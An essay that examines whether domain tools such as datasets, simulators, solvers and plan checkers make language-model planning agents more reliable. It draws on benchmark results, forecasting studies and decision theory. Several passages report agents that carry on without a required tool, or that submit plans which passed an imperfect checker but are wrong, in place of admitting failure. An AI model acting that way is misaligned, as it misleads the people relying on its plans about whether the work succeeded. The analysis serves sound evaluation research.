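# Language-model agents in domain planning: do datasets, simulators and experiments make them more reliable?

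## Planning agents, their tools and what reliability means

Operators of Earth-observation satellites have to decide which satellite photographs which place, and when. A typical case in *AstroAgentBench*, a set of space-mission problems by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), has 20 to 28 satellites, 1,614 to 1,970 requests for photographs, and a twelve-hour horizon. Each entry in the schedule names a satellite, a request, a start time and an end time. The satellite needs the right kind of camera and a clear view of the target for the whole interval. It also needs time to turn between targets, and it must not tilt the camera too far from straight down or run its battery flat.

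Domain planning means choosing a sequence or schedule of actions that reaches a goal under the constraints of a particular field. Deciding when to impose and lift restrictions during an epidemic is one example. Specialists have written dedicated scheduling programs for such problems for decades. More recently, researchers have tried large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text and can take a problem described in ordinary words. A common argument is that language models, like human experts, plan better when they can consult datasets, run computational models and carry out experiments. Even if they do, they may only be better on average, not more reliable.

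### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Ordinary software gives the model the task and a list of available tools, runs whatever tool the model's output names, and adds the result to the text that the model receives on the next turn.

Wang and colleagues recorded a run in which an agent had to design a group of satellites and schedule their observations. The agent wrote a first plan to a file, then issued a command to run a checking program on it. The program returned "off-nadir angle 30.041 deg exceeds 30.000 deg", meaning that a camera would have pointed 0.041 degrees too far from straight down. The agent attributed this to a mismatch between its own orbit calculation and the checker's, rewrote the calculation with a more exact orbital model, and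 eventually produced a plan that passed. The tool only returned the error message; the model had to call the tool, read the number correctly and fix the cause, and any of these steps can go wrong even when the tool is right.

People use "planning" to mean proposing a plan, checking it or carrying it out, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for deciding which steps to take and in what order, and calls carrying them out "execution". It tested execution alone by giving models the plan and every number they needed to keep a running sum over many turns. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and models that reasoned first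 lasted far longer. Still, because a model can make mistakes while carrying out a correct plan, failure on a long task is weak evidence that the plan was bad.

Proposing a complete plan can also be harder than proposing only the next few steps. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues asked models either for a complete plan before any action, or for the next few steps given the results so far. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 19.5% of the complete plans right and 57.6% of the next steps. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, released a year later, which got 74.5% and 77.4%. A study that scores only next steps may therefore overstate how well a weak model plans.

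### What each kind of tool supplies

A domain tool is anything outside the model that it can call for a field's knowledge or computation.

| Tool | What it supplies | In satellite scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Recorded facts | Orbits, camera types, the list of requests |
| Simulator | Predicted consequences of an action or plan | Battery charge through the day if the schedule runs |
| Experiment | Observed consequences | What a real satellite reports after it has turned and taken the picture |
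| Solver | A plan, once someone has stated the problem formally | A schedule that completes as many valuable requests as possible |
| Plan checker, or verifier | A verdict on a proposed plan | "Valid", or the rule that the plan breaks |

Datasets, simulators, experiments and solvers can each mislead an agent in a different way. A dataset may be out of date or lack the case at hand. A simulator can cover actions that nobody has tried, but only as well as its rules match the world. When a program has learned those rules from data instead of taking them from experts, researchers call the simulator a world model. An experiment lets an agent observe a result instead of predicting it, but it takes time and money, its measurements are noisy, and some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, a satellite that points the wrong way during a pass cannot repeat that pass. A solver needs the problem in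 a formal notation, such as the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and if the problem is misstated, even a perfect solution to it will be a bad plan.

A plan checker checks only the rules written into it, and the error messages of tools in general have the same limit. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, gives agents an airline's booking software and written policy. The software rejects a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but it does not enforce the baggage allowance, so an agent can charge for the wrong number of bags without getting an error.

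Many systems combine several tools. CALMS, the prototype assistant in *Opportunities for retrieval and tool augmented large language models in scientific facilities*, looks up the documentation of large X-ray and nanoscience laboratories and operates their instruments. An overall success rate for such a system would not show which tool was responsible for its successes.

### Reliability and average success

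Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given period under given conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says this definition does not carry over directly to language-model agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which mix of tasks an agent will meet, or what its operating conditions are. Domain planning partly avoids the first problem, since a plan checker defines what a broken plan is. A workable definition of reliability for planning agents is how consistently the agent succeeds over repeated attempts and changed conditions, and whether it reports the problem when it cannot succeed.

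Consistency has a standard measure, pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced. It is the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and compute

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of c. Six successes in ten attempts give 15/45, or one third, for k = 2. At k = 1, both measures equal the ordinary average success rate.

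Suppose two agents both average 60%. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so its pass^8 (success on all eight tries) and its pass@8 (success on at least one) are both 60%. The second has a 60% chance on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%, and its pass@8 is 99.9%. Someone who can run the agent eight times and recognise a good plan would pick the second. A satellite operator who will send up whatever plan the agent produces should pick the first and not use it for the tasks it fails.

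Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o averaged 61% on the retail half of τ-bench, with a pass^8 below 25%. Newer models do better, but the gap between average and repeated success remains. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% with a pass^20 of 47.5%, and Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% with a pass^20 of 17.6%. If Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so most of its success must come from tasks that it nearly always completes. Kimi-K3 has far fewer such tasks, although its average is only nine points lower.

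Technical work shows a similar split. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 problems in finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures, with five runs of each. Putting the models in a simple agent loop raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts for all six models, but it raised the chance of succeeding in all three attempts for only four. The highest chance of succeeding in all three was 78.8%.

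A high pass^k can reflect a high average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately, with a score of (2p − 1)² per task, where p is the success rate on that task. The first agent above would get 1 and the second 0.04. An agent that always fails would also get 1, so the score is of little use without the average. It is one of their twelve measures, which also cover robustness (to tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions), predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and the severity of rule violations.

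They applied the set to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a collection of open-ended research tasks. Most models performed well even when one call in five hit an artificial fault. Rewording the instructions harmed many of them more, which is surprising if one expects broken tools to be the main weakness. However, neither benchmark closely resembles specialist planning, and the team used only one agent design on each.

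The last part of the definition matters because some planning tasks have no solution. Sun and colleagues took 100 solvable tasks and made each one impossible in four ways. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints but 40% of those with missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of the tasks in which a necessary tool had been removed. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but an agent that carries on without its simulator could be worse than one that never had it. Evaluations also need to measure refusals on solvable tasks, since an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on the impossible ones.

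### How errors compound over a plan

Small failure rates compound over a plan with many steps. If each of 30 steps independently succeeds 98% of the time, the whole plan succeeds 0.98³⁰ of the time, or about 55%. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to solve for the number of steps. With success rate p per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. That chance reaches 50% at about 34 steps for p = 98% and about 69 steps for p = 99%, so raising per-step success by that one percentage point doubles the length of plan an agent can complete at the same odds.

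This is a good part of the case for tools. Suppose a plan checker catches every bad step and the agent can retry each one once, with the same chance of failure. The failure rate per step drops from 2% to 0.04%, and the 30-step plan succeeds almost 99% of the time. But this result requires the checker to catch everything and the second try to be independent of the first. It may not be, because a model that has misunderstood a constraint will probably misunderstand it again.

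The formula assumes that steps are independent, accuracy stays constant and the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption by planting errors in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Accuracy also fell in larger models, but largely not in models that reason before answering. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes runs that tend either to go well or to fail completely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) addresses the problem by dividing a task into the smallest possible pieces and having a model handle one at a time. A satellite schedule is harder to divide, because every photograph draws on the same battery and delays the next one. The 55% is best used as a baseline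 for comparison with real agents.

### What a study needs

To show that a tool makes planning more reliable, a study first needs a no-tool control, which runs the same model on the same tasks without the tool. An ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its effect, can serve the same purpose. Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions. Success on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, but on the retail tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because the retail rules are close to common sense. Without the ablation, the higher retail score could have suggested that the policy helped more there.

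Agents compared with and without a tool also need the same number of attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that a coding agent solved 34.4% of its tasks on one attempt and 52.9% when any success in five attempts counted. An agent that gets five attempts with a tool will easily beat one that gets a single attempt without it, even if the tool only picks out the attempt that worked.

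The second requirement is repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. Each set-up's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the models' sampling randomness to zero did not remove the differences. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 runs and a one-point gain about 36.

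Domain planning benchmarks are usually much smaller, which makes this worse. Random variation in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes nearly 6 points on 35 similar ones. Wang and colleagues ran each agent once on each of 35 cases, and they note that their error margins leave out variation between runs. One of their agents scored between 70 and 75 on four satellite-scheduling cases and zero on the fifth, where it submitted an empty schedule. Its mean of 58.45 is not close to any of the five scores, and a single run doesn't show whether the fifth case was too hard for the agent or it failed by chance.

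Third, the score must not come from the tool under test. If an agent revises a plan until a simulator predicts success, and the same simulator then grades the plan, the grade measures agreement with the simulator, and the agent can get credit for a plan that works only because of the simulator's mistakes. Valid tool calls do not show success either, since Li and colleagues found many failed attempts that had ended normally after valid actions. Yao and colleagues instead compare the final state of the database with the correct one, but an agent that issued a refund without asking the customer to confirm would still pass. In a physical field, the best score comes from carrying out the plan. Where that is too slow or too dangerous, the next best comes from a second simulator, built separately and on different assumptions.

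## The argument by analogy with human experts

Much of the case for giving agents domain tools rests on an analogy with people. A chemist with good simulation software designs better molecules than a chemist without it, so a language model doing a chemist's work should benefit too. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Human experts make better decisions when they can consult datasets, run models and carry out experiments.
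2. The reasons for this also apply to language models.
3. Language models can choose the right tool, operate it and read its output correctly.
4. The tools are accurate enough for the decision at hand.

If all four hold, agents with domain tools should plan better on average than agents without them, but that alone would not make them more reliable.

### The case for specialist tools

Corin Wagen's *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* (2026) is one of the fullest defences of the argument. Wagen, who works full-time on commercial simulation software for chemistry and materials science, admits to being "clearly a bit biased". The essay lists four benefits of tools: stored expertise, an external check on reasoning, more efficient computation and an audit trail.

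Wagen illustrates stored expertise with molecular dynamics, which simulates how the atoms of a protein and a drug molecule move. An agent starting from scratch has to decide how to add missing hydrogen atoms, which approximation of the forces to use, how long to let the system settle and how many times to repeat the run. Wagen grants that current models can often make these choices well if they have time to correct themselves. But an agent that has to screen compounds, simulate the best ones and propose twenty more needs each step to work routinely, and a ready-made tool has most of the decisions built in. Because small failure rates compound over a long plan, such a tool could help a lot even when the model usually gets each step right.

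The external check matters most where a model reasons badly. Language models work mainly with text and can struggle with three-dimensional shapes, so a model may wrongly predict that a molecule fits into a pocket on a protein. A docking program, which computes how the two fit together, can correct this error. Wagen adds in a footnote that docking is good at finding molecules that are too big for the pocket but bad at predicting how tightly a molecule will bind. An agent should therefore rely on docking for the first task but not the second.

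A specialized tool can save computation even when a model could do the task itself, just as a person who can do long multiplication still uses a calculator. Wagen concedes that Claude predicts NMR shifts, the signals chemists use to work out a molecule's structure, about as well as the common programs ChemDraw and MNova. He would still rather use a small dedicated model, which runs faster and is easier to retrain on new data. This argument is mostly about efficiency, although an agent that needs less computation to test each plan can also test more plans.

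Some drug companies already run every molecule their chemists design through the same set of simulations. If an agent uses those simulations too, staff can compare its choices with their own and look back through its tool calls when something goes wrong. This audit trail does not improve a plan directly.

Gabe Gomes, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar view by building Coscientist, a 2023 system in which a language model plans and runs chemistry experiments. In an interview with Smith (2025), *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*, he said the work had shown that language models "alone aren't enough". In what Gomes calls a passive setting, a model answers from its training and may invent a synthesis procedure, which is dangerous if the procedure mixes incompatible chemicals. In an active setting, the model can search the literature,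 calculate properties or run the reaction.

This is a builder's account of a system, and no controlled comparison supports it. Gomes was also more cautious about whether models can operate the tools than about whether they need them, called current evaluation methods insufficient, and wanted tests of whether models choose the right tools in a logical order and adapt when a tool fails.

### Will models outgrow the tools?

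Some people expect AI to make specialist tools obsolete, either by writing its own simulations or by reasoning from first principles without them. Wagen has mostly heard this view in conversation. It deserves to be taken seriously because existing scientific software has many flaws, and general methods with more computing power have repeatedly outperformed systems hand-built from expert knowledge. Claude's NMR predictions are a small example of a general model catching up with dedicated software.

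An agent that writes its own simulator is still using a simulator, so this version of the argument is mainly a problem for simulator vendors. However, an agent that has misunderstood a constraint may build the same mistake into both the plan and the program that tests it, which is a new problem. In the run that Wang and colleagues recorded, only a separate checking program exposed the error in the agent's orbit calculation.

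Whether a model can do without simulation probably depends on the field. In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Melissa Du, a research engineer at Radical Numerics, argues that reasoning is enough where a compact theory exists. For example, temperature and pressure predict how a gas behaves without anyone having to track its molecules. Biologists have found no equivalent shortcut for the roughly 10 billion protein molecules in a human cell, because it matters which molecules they are. Du also argues against just waiting for better language models. A future model may be able to design a simulator of human biology, but it will need measurements that only laboratories can supply.

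Du's answer is convincing for biology but much less so for satellite scheduling, where the rules are known and a capable model could write most of the simulator itself. Weather forecasting lies somewhere in between. GraphCast, a specialist model that Google DeepMind released in 2023, beat the leading physics-based forecasts and took under a minute to predict ten days of weather. It is not a language model, and, as Du points out, DeepMind trained it on the output of decades of physics-based modelling.

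### Weather forecasters and their models

Weather forecasting is also the best evidence that human experts do better with models. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examined five decades of forecasts by a US government centre. The threat score is the number of correct forecasts of an event divided by the number of times it was forecast, happened or both. For an inch or more of rain the next day, the forecasters' score doubled between 1960 and 2012.

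From 1993 to 2012, the forecasters' yearly scores rose and fell with those of two American computer models, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.88. Easier weather in some years could explain part of this, and better observations would have helped both people and models. There was also no comparison group of forecasters working without models. But beyond 36 hours ahead, the forecasters relied almost entirely on blends of model output, so most of the improvement at that range probably came from the models.

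The forecasters also improved on the models' forecasts. Their next-day rain scores were 20–40% better than those of the two American models and 5–15% better than those of the stronger European one. Their slight changes to an automatic temperature forecast reduced its error by about 5%, while changes of more than 8°F reduced it by about 15%, which suggests they could often tell when the automatic forecast was badly wrong.

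However, the human forecasters did not beat the best automatic forecasts, which combine many model runs and correct for known biases. The two were about equal on heavy rain in 2012. The corrected European forecast was significantly better than the forecasters at predicting maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead.

In hurricane track forecasting too, experts who could consult an AI model have recently done worse than the model alone. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, checked the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts for 2025, the first season in which its staff used AI models in daily work. The official Atlantic track forecasts beat every model in the comparison except Google DeepMind's, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The gap had grown by early September 2026, when Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues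 to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days.

They did so partly on purpose. Forecasters adjust a track gradually, at some loss of accuracy, because it is hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii that month, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. This steadiness between successive forecasts differs from an agent's consistency over repeated attempts, but a planner may value both for similar reasons.

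Hurricane models also show how much the required accuracy depends on the decision. In 2025 the European centre's AI model predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's, but its predictions of their strength were worse than a simple estimate from past climate. An emergency planner could reasonably have used it to decide which coast to evacuate, but not to decide whether buildings there would withstand the wind.

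### Experts against formulas

Psychologists' evidence about experts is much less flattering. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes ranging from success at college to violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) also describes a later review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, while 65 showed no difference. That review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

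These studies compare experts with formulas, so they do not directly test whether using a formula helps an expert. They do show that experts can have the data and still combine it poorly. Lewis Goldberg published an experiment in 1970 in which 29 clinicians judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments to imitate that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because each formula applied the clinician's own rule consistently and the clinician did not.

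This reason carries over well to language models, which also give different answers to the same problem on different runs. An agent that estimates a battery's charge itself will be less consistent than a battery simulator. The simulator helps only if the agent uses its answer.

Kahneman, who had long documented errors of judgment, and Klein, who had long studied skilled professionals, wrote a paper together to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only when the situation contains valid cues to what will happen and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting commanders meet both conditions. Klein found that they usually considered only one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They can plan skillfully without an external tool because they simulate the plan mentally, an ability that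 took them more than a decade of fighting fires to develop. The premise that experts do better with tools is therefore not true of every expert or every decision.

According to Kahneman and Klein, formulas do best when the cues are too weak for people to find or use consistently, or when events are so predictable that people fail only through lapses of attention. A good formula also requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, confidence that it includes the right variables, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Satellite orbits meet these requirements, but the first weeks of an epidemic of a new disease hardly do, and a simulator built on earlier diseases could give wrong predictions with high confidence.

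Even where the rules are fixed, planning software does not always outperform people. MIT News describes a study in which 36 MIT students worked on problems from two planning competitions, one about routing planes and the other about positioning satellites. The students had half an hour per problem, the same as the automatic planners, and produced better plans. MIT students are not typical people, and planning software may have improved since, but the result is a reason not to assume that a solver's plan must be better than one an agent could write itself.

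### People who take advice from machines

The closest human equivalent to an agent with a tool is a person who receives a program's answer and then decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

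People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, people and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

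If agents behave in the same way, comparing them only with a no-tool control is not enough, because an agent could improve greatly when given a scheduling program and still produce worse schedules than the program alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) likewise notes that when an AI is more accurate than a person, the person can improve by always following it, which raises the question of why the person is involved. Studies of planning agents should therefore also test the tool alone wherever it can produce a plan by itself. An agent that does worse than the program may still be worth having if it turns a request in ordinary language into the program's formal input.

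Most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, which is only a small part of planning. On tasks that required people to create something, the combination outperformed the better partner by 0.19, but with only 34 results the difference was not statistically significant. Results also varied widely between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to how any one system will perform.

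People can err by trusting a machine too much or too little. Kahneman and Klein cite experiments on automation bias by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which operators became more passive and less watchful when an algorithm was in charge. Vaccaro and colleagues describe people who ignored good advice because they disliked automation. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

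In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think these results are too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn what the AI was good at. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 included such feedback.

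In experiments that explained the AI's answers, the human-AI combination outperformed the better partner alone by 0.3 standard deviations when there was feedback, and fell short by 0.31 when there was none. The uncertainty range for the first figure includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback by design, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The result is still plausible, because an explanation is more useful to someone who has seen how often such explanations are wrong.

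Another way to use two sources is to collect their answers separately and combine them by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of doctors and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the doctors and the AI systems made different mistakes. An agent that has already seen the simulator's answer cannot provide an independent second opinion.

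### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The analogy is strongest for exact, repetitive computation. People and language models are both inconsistent at it, while a program does it the same way each time. The analogy also holds for facts that neither people nor models could work out by thinking, such as today's wind speed or the charge in a particular satellite's battery.

The analogy is weaker on knowledge of the tool. Forecasters learn their models' faults over years. A training course from UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, teaches them which of a model's limitations they can correct for. Novak and colleagues found that the centre's advantage over the European rain forecast nearly doubled in about five years, and thought the staff might be learning when to depart from it.

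An agent may first learn of a tool from a name and a few lines of description in its prompt. Its training data may have included a lot about a well-known program, but probably nothing about a laboratory's private simulator. Unless its developers save notes from earlier runs, it also starts each run without knowing what faults it found before. It is then in much the same position as the people in Berger and colleagues' typical experiment, who never found out whether the advice they took was right.

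Experts are also held responsible for their results. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers usually refuse to give judgments outside their competence, and suggest that this is partly because they get clear feedback and face direct consequences for mistakes. An agent faces no such consequences when its plan fails. Training could still teach it to refuse, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom refused when Sun and colleagues removed a tool it needed.

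Some of the differences favour agents. Novak and colleagues mention a worry that forecasters will lose the ability to spot a model's errors as automation takes over more of their work. A language model with fixed weights does not get out of practice, and it can run a simulator a thousand times without getting bored. Developers can also list a tool's known faults in its description, which gives an agent some of what a forecaster learns over a career, but someone must first find those faults by comparing the tool's predictions with what happened.

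## What theory says an outside source can add

A free tool could never, on average, harm a reasoner who knew exactly how far to trust it. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, but the idea was older. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) draws attention to another in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

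### Free information and the ideal reasoner

Suppose a satellite can photograph one of two places each day. A coast is worth 7 points if the sky there is clear and nothing if it is cloudy, and half of all days are cloudy. An inland site is always clear and worth 4 points. Without a forecast, the coast is worth 3.5 points on average, so the operator should always choose the inland site. Now suppose the operator gets a free forecast of the coast's weather that is right 80% of the time. After a forecast of clear sky, the coast is worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 points on average, so the operator should choose it. After a forecast of cloud, the operator should stay inland. Using the forecast this way raises the average from 4 points to 4.8.

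Good's proof generalises this. Let g(e, a) be the expected value of action a when the evidence turns out to be e, multiplied by the probability of e. Then

Σₑ maxₐ g(e, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ g(e, a).

The left side is the expected value when the reasoner sees the evidence before choosing the best action, averaged over everything the evidence might be. The right side is the expected value of the best single action chosen without seeing it. The left side cannot be smaller, because a reasoner who has seen the evidence can still choose the action they would have chosen without it. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best whatever the evidence is.

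This result is about averages, and reliability can fall even when the average rises. The operator without a forecast scores 4 points every day, while the operator with one scores nothing on the one day in ten when the forecast is for clear sky but the coast is cloudy.

The proof, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, assumes that gathering the evidence does not change the situation. His counterexample, from an Abbott and Costello film, is Costello checking that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that the reasoner expects to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best action by those beliefs. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further exceptions, such as cases where other people react to someone having gathered information. The option to ignore the evidence also matters. *Value of Information under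 Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can leave cautious decision-makers who cannot put exact probabilities on events worse off if they have to act on it.

If an agent does worse on average with a tool, and using the tool did not change the situation, the cause should be the time and money that tool calls take, misuse such as misreading a correct output, or misplaced trust. The satellite example shows the effect of misplaced trust. If the forecast is no better than a coin toss but the operator believes it is right 80% of the time, the average falls to 3.75 points, less than the operator would get by ignoring it. Following the forecast is better than ignoring it only if it is right more than 57% of the time. Language models are not ideal reasoners, and experiments have found agents that do worse with tools.

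### Generating plans and checking them

A plan checker is useful because checking a plan is usually much easier than finding one. With ten possible actions at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible plans, but a checker only has to go through the 30 steps of the plan it is given.

The simplest way to use a checker is to generate plans until one passes. If each independent attempt has a chance p of being right and the checker never makes a mistake, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

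1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3 and k = 10, this is 97%. Checking improves consistency even more. An agent that submits its first plan unchecked would succeed eight times in a row only 0.007% of the time, compared with about 80% for one that makes up to ten checked attempts each time. In the 3% of runs where no plan passes, the agent that checks its plans can also report that it failed.

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts every good plan but also a fraction f of the bad ones. The share of accepted plans that are good is then

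p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.05, a thousand attempts produce 300 good plans and 700 bad ones. The checker passes 35 of the bad plans, so about 90% of the plans it accepts are good. On a harder task with p = 0.05, there are only 50 good plans and the same checker passes about 48 bad ones, so the share drops to 51%. The checker's approval is therefore much weaker evidence that a plan is good when the planner rarely produces good plans.

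More attempts do not help with this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if an agent submits a random plan from those that passed, its chance of being right is the share above multiplied by the chance that anything passed at all. More attempts raise only the second factor. For the harder task, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Submits a right plan | Submits a wrong plan | Submits nothing |
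|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 50 | 51% | 48% | 1% |

The success rate rises tenfold, but the agent also goes from almost always admitting failure to submitting a bad plan about half the time. Someone who measured only the success rate would miss the second change. A better checker would help far more than extra attempts, because cutting f, the rate at which the checker accepts bad plans, from 5% to 0.5% raises the share of accepted plans that are good from 51% to 91%.

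Whether the agent should submit an accepted plan depends on how much harm a bad one would do. If a good plan is worth 1 and a bad one is worth −c, submitting is worthwhile on average only when the probability that the plan is good exceeds c/(1 + c). For c = 4 that threshold is 80%, so the agent should submit on the easier task but not on the harder one.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this trade-off on short programming problems. It used each problem's standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to judge whether solutions were actually correct. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models plotted, even ignoring the cost of generating the attempts. Later attempts did more harm because solutions to the easy problems had already passed, leaving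 the hard ones, where p is low. Current models would find these problems easy, but the same pattern should appear wherever tasks vary in difficulty and the checker misses some errors.

The fraction f also depends on which model wrote the plans. On the same kind of problem, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Presumably a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Stroebl and colleagues found that the weaker models' accepted programs were still wrong more often, because far more of their programs were wrong to begin with. But a value of f measured with last year's model may be much too low for this year's.

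Rejecting good plans does less damage than accepting bad ones, as long as the agent can try again. If the agent has only one attempt, a checker that rejects good plans can be worse than no checker. Iyengar calculated that filtering a single attempt through a language-model checker lowered the share of problems one software-repair agent solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, though the checker presumably also stopped some bad repairs.

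In all these formulas, each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. An agent that reads an error message and fixes the fault can do better, as the agent in the camera-angle example did, and the LLM-Modulo framework designs planning systems around such feedback. The size of the improvement depends on how well the model uses the messages, which only experiments can determine.

### Mistakes that repeat

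The 97% above is correct only if attempts are independent and tasks equally hard, and neither is realistic. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. Ten tries should include a right answer for 96% of problems according to the formula. Iyengar found 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model, Gemma-7B, raised success by only 1.6 points, because it got stuck on mostly the same problems. The gain would have been 5 points if the two models had failed independently.

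Language models that act as checkers also repeat each other's mistakes. Iyengar studied how eight such models judged 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts therefore slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, majority voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 points. Whether more verdicts help depends on whether most judges reject most wrong answers.

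Using a judge from another company does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. Self-checking seems to be even worse. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

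This is a good argument for conventional plan checkers, whose mistakes don't come from the same training data as the agent's. But these checkers do repeat their mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied an automatic checker of mathematical answers and found that its errors on eight attempts at one problem carried about as much information as errors on 1.7 independent attempts. The errors clustered most where the checker had to interpret the structure of an answer, such as a fraction or an interval.

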